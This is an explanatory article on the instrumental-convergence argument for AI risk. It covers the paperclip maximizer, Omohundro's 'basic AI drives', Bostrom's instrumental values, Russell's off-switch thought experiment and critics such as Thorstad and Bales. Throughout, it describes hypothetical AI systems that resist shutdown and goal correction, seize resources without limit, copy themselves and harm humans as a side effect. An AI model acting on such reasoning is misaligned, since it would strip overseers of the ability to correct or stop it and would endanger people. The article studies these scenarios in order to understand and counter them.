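# Would a superintelligence treat humans as raw material? The instrumental-convergence argument and what AI researchers think of it

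## The worry and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence argue that a highly capable AI system could destroy humanity without wanting to harm it. People, and the land and energy they depend on, would be useful for reaching the system's goal, and nothing in that goal would count against using them up. This is called the instrumental-convergence argument after one of its steps, the claim that systems with very different goals would all have a use for the same few things, such as energy, materials and their own continued operation.

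The best-known statement of the worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line ends a passage about a machine that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such a machine would not need robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky argued that the rearranging would kill everyone unless the machine specifically took into account what happens to living things.

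The sentence describes a machine that is dangerous without malice. Unlike the machines in most films about AI, Yudkowsky's neither resents nor fears its makers. Similarly, a farmer who ploughs a field destroys the mouse nests in it without hating mice. The idea has reached the general press. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, lists the conversion of the Earth into paper clip factories beside nuclear war and engineered disease. Its reporters write that an AI acting against its makers' wishes would not be acting out of malice.

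### The paperclip thought experiment

The factories come from a famous thought experiment that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He first used it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, imagining one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. In the second version, some pages later, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine starts turning first the Earth "and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

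*Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others, defines the machine more exactly, as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility function, the numerical score it gives to possible outcomes, is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. Ten paperclips that last a year therefore score the same as one that lasts ten years. The agent only has to prefer, of any two plans whose consequences it has worked out, the one with more expected paperclips. It does not have to find the best of all possible plans. What happens to people affects the score only if it changes the number of paperclips.

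It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to making endless paperclips in passing in March 2003, in a post to a futurist mailing list called Extropians. Bostrom presented his paper that summer, but he must have written it some time before, and its references show that he was reading Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, Harris asked about the origin. Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. The volunteers who edit the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, have also changed whom they credit. An older entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom. The wiki's revision history shows that an editor later credited conversations between the two men, and the current entry, *Squiggle maximizer (formerly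 paperclip maximizer)*, credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

The wiki's editors explain that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, has little apparent danger or emotional charge. Yudkowsky gave Harris a different reason. Somebody had been arguing that people should not constrain minds smarter than their own, since whatever those minds create will be worthwhile, even if humans cannot understand it. Yudkowsky said he had a great deal of sympathy with the feeling but thought it factually wrong about what a powerful AI would do. He needed an example of a future that is worthless even to someone with the broadest possible idea of what might be valuable, and he chose a universe full of paperclips.

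Yudkowsky has since complained that people misread the paperclip example. In the popular version, a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and the AI follows its instructions too far. Yudkowsky told Harris that people at a leading laboratory are "not dumb enough" to give a powerful AI that instruction. He worried instead that engineers would try to give a system a sensible goal, fail for technical reasons, and end up with a system that pursues something close to random, such as a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Researchers now call the popular version a failure of outer alignment (the makers specified the wrong goal) and Yudkowsky's version a failure of inner alignment (the makers specified one goal and training produced another). The wiki's editors renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer" to stop the confusion. But the popular reading has some basis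 in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which includes programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal system.

The LessWrong wiki entry also gives examples with other goals. One AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and converts all available matter into computer processors to do it. Another is built to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

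### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's 2003 definition is close to this, and it includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. A pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, are not superintelligences because each can do only one thing. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, since nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

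A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Suppose a woman saves money to buy a train ticket to visit her sister. If she wants the visit for its own sake, it is her final goal, and the money and the ticket are instrumental. The same thing can be one agent's final goal and another's instrumental goal. Yudkowsky asked Harris to imagine a visitor from another dimension who pays humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would keep growing food and doing research because those things would help them make more. But they would want the paperclips only for the payment, whereas a paperclip maximizer wants them for their own sake.

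"Wants" need not imply any feeling here. In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky reduced the maximizer to two factual questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number of them. A machine only has to keep working out the answer to the second question and then carry out the plan to be a paperclip maximizer. Knowing a system's goal also lets people predict some things about it, even if it is much cleverer than they are. People watching AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could tell that it would probably win, even though they couldn't tell where it would play next.

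*Indifference* means having goals that give human welfare no weight. It differs from both wanting to harm people and caring about them a little. A motorist who drives through a cloud of midges without slowing even slightly for their sake is indifferent to them. Nate Soares runs MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

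*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. Human institutions often produce the same kind of mismatch. For example, a company that pays call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish will get many short calls and many customers with unsolved problems. The word "misalignment" covers a wide range because people want different amounts from AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes narrow alignment, where a system does something like cure Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, from ambitious alignment, where it does the right thing in general and helps bring about a good future on the largest scale. The reporters in the ABC News story use "misalignment" when an AI acts without authorisation, coordinates with other AIs or evades oversight. Such behaviour can be a sign of a mismatch, but a system may also have a mismatch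 that nobody has noticed yet.

The argument depends on a system being very capable as well as misaligned and indifferent to human welfare. Indifference and misalignment are not dangerous in themselves. A chess program gives human welfare no weight, and a chatbot that flatters users who want the truth is misaligned, but both do little damage.

### Raw material or workforce

An AI that valued humans only as resources could use them up as raw material, along with their land, food and energy supply. Or it could keep them as workers and trading partners for as long as they were useful.

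The line about atoms concerns raw material, but "made of atoms" is a slightly misleading phrase, since on Soares's account most of what an AI would take from people is outside their bodies. He points out in *But why would the AI kill us* that if a system enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze and everyone on it would die without the system having touched them.

An AI might keep people because it needs their work or because it cares about them, and the first reason could run out, as it did for horses. People kept enormous numbers of horses for transport and farm work until the motor car arrived, and then the number fell dramatically. Soares notes that the horses still around after they stopped being economically useful are there because some people like them. Cows are still useful, and he suggests that one big reason humans have not taken them apart is that nobody yet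 knows how to make anything more useful out of the parts.

Estimates of how soon AI would stop needing humans differ sharply. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have better options than humans for almost any task. Their example is chess, where a human and an AI playing as a team do better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, debate when AI could sustain itself physically. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under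 10% within twenty years, with fifty years as his middle estimate and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He is doubtful because robot hands are clumsy, robots wear out, and much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is in the heads of its staff.

Cotra thinks an AI would probably have to be self-sufficient to cause complete human extinction, since an AI that killed its own maintenance workers would soon stop running. But its need for workers would protect only those workers, and they would have to work on terms they wouldn't choose. Lee can imagine a decade or more in which an AI could in principle run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

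### The argument as a chain

Written out, the argument has five links.

1. Someone builds a very capable AI system that pursues goals.
2. The system's goals give humans little or no weight.
3. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. The system gains enough power to act on this.
5. Sparing humans costs the system more than it is worth to the system.

If all five links hold, the system uses up people or the things they need to live. The second link relies on the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. The third is the instrumental-convergence thesis itself, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and then Bostrom developed.

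The argument works only if all five links hold. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. These illustrative figures show how two people who differ moderately on every link can differ greatly on the conclusion. Even if a link fails, AI could still be dangerous in other ways. A government or a terrorist group could use it to build weapons, for example, a danger that many researchers in the ABC News story take more seriously than AI systems deciding by themselves to end humanity.

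Some critics dismiss the whole chain. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the same reporters that doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Critics who address the links separately mostly dispute the second, fourth and fifth. On the first link, people argue mainly about when such a system will arrive and whether it will pursue goals in the sense the argument needs. Few deny the mild form of the third, that resources are useful for most purposes, but people disagree about how far a system would go to get them.

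In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky said that newcomers tend to get stuck at one of two links in the argument. People with a high regard for intelligence readily believe that a superintelligence would be powerful, but they doubt the second link because they cannot see why anything so clever would spend its time on paperclips. Harris gave the example of the physicist David Deutsch, who expects AIs to be something like humanity's descendants, with values continuous with our own. People who think of computers as lifeless things that follow orders accept that one might make paperclips, but they doubt the fourth link because they cannot believe that a machine could become so powerful. The astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson showed this doubt when he told Harris that he would unplug a misbehaving AI or take a shotgun to it.

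The fifth link depends on how the value the system places on human survival, plus anything it gains from human work, compares with what it could make from the matter, land and energy that people occupy, plus the risk that they get in its way, for instance by building a competing superintelligence. The second link therefore has to be stronger than it looks. If sparing people would take few of its resources, an AI that cared about humanity only slightly might leave it alone. Soares accepts that an AI which enjoyed having humans around would not kill them, but he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

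## Why different goals would lead to the same sub-goals

The third step in the argument is the claim that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve most goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He wanted to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, and his favourite example is a chess-playing robot.

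The robot's utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Omohundro predicted that once such a robot became powerful enough, it would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. He compared its behavior to that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

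*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later put each step of the reasoning into a single sentence. A system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it's off. It should try to get more resources, copy itself and improve its algorithms if doing so would help it play more or better chess. It should also resist anyone who would change its goal so that it plays less. The reasoning doesn't depend on chess or computers, and Omohundro also applied it to companies, committees and bacteria.

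Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that a person might struggle to resist. He pointed out that nearly everyone files a tax return, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and a machine might guard its power supply for the same reason.

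*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objected to the chess example, arguing that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside chess. This is right about the chess programs that exist. Deep Blue searched through positions on a board, and its calculations did not represent the power switch or the people in the room. But the post conceded that the drives would follow for a system whose actions reach further. Omohundro's reasoning applies only to systems that can work out how events in the wider world, including events that affect the systems themselves, would help or hinder their goals.

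### Bostrom's five values

Bostrom gave the claim its name and its standard wording. His instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain sub-goals, which he called instrumental values, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. If he is right, people can predict some of what a superintelligence would pursue without knowing its final goal, although they may not be able to predict how it would do so. Bostrom discussed five instrumental values, and he qualified them more than most people who repeat the argument do.

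The first sub-goal is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularized this point with the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. According to an article in Scientific American, the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

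In a 2019 debate with other AI researchers, Russell reduced the story to a toy model. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button, and he called this "a simple mathematical observation". Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Even if the chance were one in a billion, the robot would press the button, because its expected reward would still be slightly higher.

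Russell is right about the toy model, but the result depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button. If the robot loses 0.05 for switching off a human, pressing is worth 0.95, so the robot leaves the human alone at a 1% risk and presses only when the risk goes above 5%. According to an Alignment Forum entry, the coffee argument holds by default, when nobody has taken other measures against it, and only if the robot understands that it can't get the coffee while it is off.

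Russell himself has proposed one such measure, a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. In his slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, an owner who knows which case is true will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 (0.6 × 10). The robot therefore gains by leaving its off-switch working. But the gain disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. The gain also depends on the robot caring about the owner's wishes.

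A goal does not always lead to self-preservation either. Omohundro mentioned a system whose goal is to turn itself off, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, the weaker of which might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. Bostrom noted that a program that can make exact duplicates of itself may not care much about any one of them. It still has reason to preserve something with its goals.

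Bostrom therefore thought that his second value, keeping one's final goals, was in a sense more fundamental than survival. An agent will do more in the future to achieve its present goals if it still has them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal because playing checkers would take time away from chess. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its sub-goals as it learns. If the reasoning holds, a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop its makers from correcting that goal.

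But an agent would do better in many situations by changing its goals. Omohundro credited one example to Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on his paper. An agent that can show its goals to others might add a desire for costly revenge, because rivals who can see it will leave the agent alone. Bostrom added that an agent might make itself value keeping promises so that others will trade with it, or delete parts of its goals that take up more memory than they are worth. People also change their goals on purpose. For example, someone may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child in a way they do not yet.

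Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) go much further, arguing that an AI might rewrite its utility function to get better at bargaining, promising and resisting blackmail, and that AIs in a very competitive environment might end up with nearly the same utility function. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun describes how goals could change less deliberately. In a society of paperclip-making machines with no central control, a machine that put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips would leave more descendants, and after long enough the paperclips might become a relic. Neither possibility offers humans much protection, because the new goals would suit whoever had bargaining power or copied themselves fastest, and this might not include people.

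Bostrom's third value is cognitive enhancement. Smarter agents make better decisions, and in standard models information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it. But these models assume that knowing things takes no resources. Bostrom's counterexample is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may also have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom thought enhancement would be very valuable in one special case, the one that worries people most, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

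Better technology, the fourth value, lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it wants. Bostrom expected a superintelligence without rivals to develop space travel and very precise manufacturing, since both would serve an enormous range of goals. But a technology is only worth developing if it gains the agent more than the resources it takes, and whether it is an improvement depends on the agent's situation. Mechanical looms made cloth cheaper, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them. Even a superintelligence in full control might avoid a technology that could destabilise it, just as a world government might prefer not to make rebellion easier.

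The fifth value, gaining resources, matters most for the question of raw material. People want far more than they need to live, largely for social reasons such as status. Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to expect that a superintelligence without those social reasons would stop at a modest amount. An agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backups and defences. After it launched a single probe that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, the copies could settle a large part of the universe without using any more of the agent's own resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to do this, because it could use resources from elsewhere to protect the planet and to calculate how best to use it.

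This reason is weaker for an agent that lacks the technology to collect resources easily, or that arrives after its competitors have taken them. It does not apply to a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom admitted that rivalry between superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

He illustrated what this means for humans with a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. People might be a threat to such a machine, he wrote, and "they certainly constitute physical resources". It might cooperate with them for years because that helps it calculate more digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them.

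### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this step needs much more support than it usually gets. He separates three increasingly strong claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, and Thorstad thinks that most defences establish little more than the first.

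Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He does pursue money in a small way, such as by hoping that his employer will keep paying him every month. Far fewer people would seek great wealth if it seriously harmed others, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad adds that this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

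Defenders of the argument can reply that scruples restrain an agent only if it has them. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and the machine that calculates pi has no other values. If he didn't care about the law or other people, and was still certain he would get away with it, it would be hard to say why he should not rob the bank. This reply seems right, but it means that convergence alone cannot show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The argument also depends on the second link in the chain, the claim that the system's goals give humans little or no weight. The next section covers the reasons for and against that claim.

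An AI that sees disempowering humans as bad might still do it if its other goals outweighed that concern. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but he notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned and would hardly threaten anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the system counts human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success at that goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

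An open-ended goal can swamp any fixed penalty, because the reward can grow without limit. Imagine an AI that scores one point for every million paperclips and loses a billion points if it disempowers humanity. It would look well behaved as long as it had only ordinary factories to run. But a plan that yielded more than a million billion extra paperclips would outweigh the penalty. At a gram each, those paperclips would take about a billion tonnes of steel, less than the world now makes in a year.

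### Goals with a limit

Most tasks that people want done have an end, such as bringing someone a cup of coffee, but a machine might keep acquiring resources even after completing one. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check that they meet the specification, then check again, and so on. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring the means to do so. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, has the same argument with ten paperclips.

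Suppose an agent must make exactly one million paperclips. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not, so its expected score equals its confidence in the count. When the machines stop, the agent is 99.9% sure it has made the right number. It can use one unit of resources on a check that finds and corrects nine in ten of the remaining possible mistakes. The first check raises its confidence to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The second adds 0.00009, and the third adds 0.000009. Together, the checks can never add more than 0.001. But each one adds something, so if using resources doesn't lower its score, the agent never stops checking.

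If the score also includes a small penalty for each unit used, the agent keeps checking only while the next check would gain more than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.00001, it makes two checks and then stops, because the third would gain slightly less than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, it makes no checks at all. Even a penalty of one trillionth stops it after nine checks.

These numbers are small because each check is very effective. If checks were less effective, so that it took 9 units to cut the doubt to a tenth and 99 to cut it to a hundredth, a tiny penalty would allow the use of many more units.

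| Penalty per unit | Units spent, effective checks | Units spent, less effective checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| One trillionth | 9 | About 31,600 |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on resources therefore works in principle, and its size need not be exact if checks are effective. It is harder to make the penalty cover everything that matters. Omohundro warned that a system designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed code instead. Similarly, if the penalty counted only the agent's own electricity, the agent could have a second machine do the checking. The penalty would also have to cover harm that uses few resources, such as locking people out of the factory so that nobody can disturb the count.

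Limited goals have another advantage, even when resources take no effort to acquire. An agent that is already 99.9% sure of success can raise its chances by at most 0.1 percentage points. If seizing more resources carried a 1% chance that people would fight back and melt down its paperclips, its chances of success would fall to 99% at best, so it would do better to leave people alone. A paperclip maximizer might take that risk because it could gain so much more. But this protects people only while they can fight back, and a superintelligence might face almost no risk from them.

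Someone could also tell the agent to stop as soon as it is 99.9% sure that it has met its goal, which removes the reason for endless checking. This doesn't rule out an extravagant plan, because taking over every steelworks on Earth would pass the same test as running one small factory. The agent would need another reason to choose the small factory, such as a preference for plans that use few resources or that people have approved. Similarly, a deadline limits self-preservation but doesn't eliminate it. A robot that cares only about coffee delivered before noon has no reason to survive past noon, but it may still guard its off-switch all morning.

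### Agents that do not maximize

The numerical examples all describe agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent scores each possible outcome, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest total. Current AI systems are trained on enormous amounts of data. Nobody writes a utility function into them, and they might not maximize any single thing.

Omohundro thought advanced systems would end up doing so anyway. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person would travel in circles, wasting time and money, and others could profit by selling the tickets. Economists have proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Omohundro inferred that a system able to improve itself would remove its inconsistencies, because any of them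 might make it waste resources.

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks this argument fails at several points. One condition in the proof, continuity, is roughly a willingness to accept a small enough risk of something terrible in return for something better. An agent that refused to accept any risk of killing people, whatever it stood to gain, would break this condition, and nobody has shown that breaking it guarantees a loss.

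Bales also doubts that becoming perfectly consistent is worthwhile. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, yet companies survive in competitive markets. Bostrom had made a similar point about betting: an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs. Bales's last objection is that the conclusion predicts nothing without further assumptions, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including the behaviour of a machine that lets people switch it off. Even someone who pays a penny for each swap from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to the apple may be acting rationally, if they wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three.

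Thorstad mentions this challenge but, perhaps wisely, does not rely on it, because defenders have a good reply. Their argument does not require a perfect maximizer. Developers train AI agents to finish long tasks and keep the versions that succeed, so they select against versions that lose track of the task, waste their budget or give up at the first obstacle. This pushes systems towards pursuing goals consistently in the situations they meet most often, which is enough for a system to recognize that it cannot finish a task after someone has turned it off. Bales accepts a weak version of this reply. He thinks pressure against exploitable behaviour could bring advanced systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

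The same training can also give a system habits that have nothing to do with finishing tasks, such as asking permission before spending money. A system with many such habits might pursue its tasks very competently without interfering with its off-switch. Bales suspects that researchers may learn more by asking which goals an advanced AI is likely to develop than by asking how closely it fits the mathematics.

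## Why an AI's goals might leave humans out

Bostrom argued that a very capable system could have goals that give humans little or no weight. Showing that anyone is likely to make such a system requires a different kind of argument, about how people build and train AI.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This skill works the same way whatever the end is. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital can find the fastest route to a casino just as well.

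He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom thought people underestimate how different minds could be because the ones they know are so alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem very different. Even an alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

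The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely, so it would still be true if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind. Bostrom added in a footnote that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects humans.

He did think that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This seemed more obvious in 2012 than it does now, because developers today usually start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

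The main philosophical objection is that greater intelligence would bring moral insight. If moral truths exist, a superintelligence should be able to discover them, as it would mathematical truths. It would then see that killing everyone to count sand is wrong, and stop.

Bostrom's first reply draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that killing is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. Bostrom's other replies do not depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. A machine might also be very good at planning without forming moral beliefs, or it might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

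Bostrom also separated intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but he pointed out that the man could still be very intelligent, since he might be extremely good at getting what he wants.

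These replies make a strong case that a brilliant, amoral agent is possible. They don't rule out a weaker form of the objection, that greater intelligence might make moral concern more likely without guaranteeing it, perhaps because a system that learns to predict people must learn what they value. The orthogonality thesis would then be true, but most superintelligences might still be decent. How likely that is depends on how AI systems get their goals.

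### What the objective omits

Stuart Russell argues that people care about far more things than anyone can list or measure, so any objective a designer writes down will omit most of them. An optimizer whose objective depends on only some features of the world will often push the others to extreme values, because it can use what they are made of to improve its score.

Suppose a town has 100 units of water a day to divide between its farms and its river. The residents need both, and their welfare equals the units the farms get multiplied by the units left in the river. The farms start with 20 units. The town then installs software whose only objective is to get as much water as possible to the farms.

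| Water for farms | Water left in river | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the software makes the residents better off, and anyone who checked on it while the farms' share was rising from 20 to 50 would conclude that it worked well. Beyond 50, every further unit does harm but still raises the software's score, so the software keeps giving the farms more water until the river is dry.

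The town could add a rule that the river must keep at least 30 units. The farms would then get 70 and welfare would be 2,100, which is better than at the start. But the river would get exactly 30 units every day, even in a hot summer when the fish needed 40. If the software could also pump groundwater, which the rule does not mention, it would pump as much as it could.

The example depends on the farms and the river sharing one water supply. If the river had its own spring that the software could not tap, the software would leave it alone. Most systems are harmless because they can't take resources from the things their objectives omit. A thermostat's objective, for example, omits nearly everything people value. A superintelligence could take such resources, since humans use the same land, energy and matter that it could use for its own projects.

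Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and none can fall below its minimum. Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state as the robot optimizes, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

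This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. But under the second theorem, the robot will eventually push human welfare below any given level, however low, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and the set of possible states at least as good as each level is compact. Compactness here roughly means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the human stays that well off. The guarantee would fail if gains in the mentioned attributes could always make up for losses in the others.

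Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, maximizing it gives about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. As in the town, the total rises at first and later falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designer includes.

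Both theorems assume that the human sets the objective once and never changes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that she can do better by revising the objective at regular intervals, or by having it cover the whole state of the world so that the robot avoids side effects. Developers are roughly revising the objective when they find a fault in a model and retrain it. This works only while the system lets them, and a capable system might have an instrumental reason to keep its current goals.

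In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measured, in bits, how much information an objective contains about its designer's preferences. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless that amount is impractically large.

Incompetent agents are safe in Marklund and colleagues' model. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a random objective, such as an arbitrary score for whatever its cameras show, would do everything it could to raise that score, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The researchers also proved that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and gives valuable results. They acknowledge that most known cases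 of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign.

They write that their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's present methods produce. But the results describe an agent that knows its environment and chooses actions only by how well their outcomes score. Developers also train models to imitate what people write and do, and this training scores the actions themselves. And a model may not end up pursuing the objective it was trained on.

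### Two ways training goes wrong

Developers do not usually write goals into modern AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they let a system try things, score the results with a reward function, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes two ways this can give a system the wrong goal.

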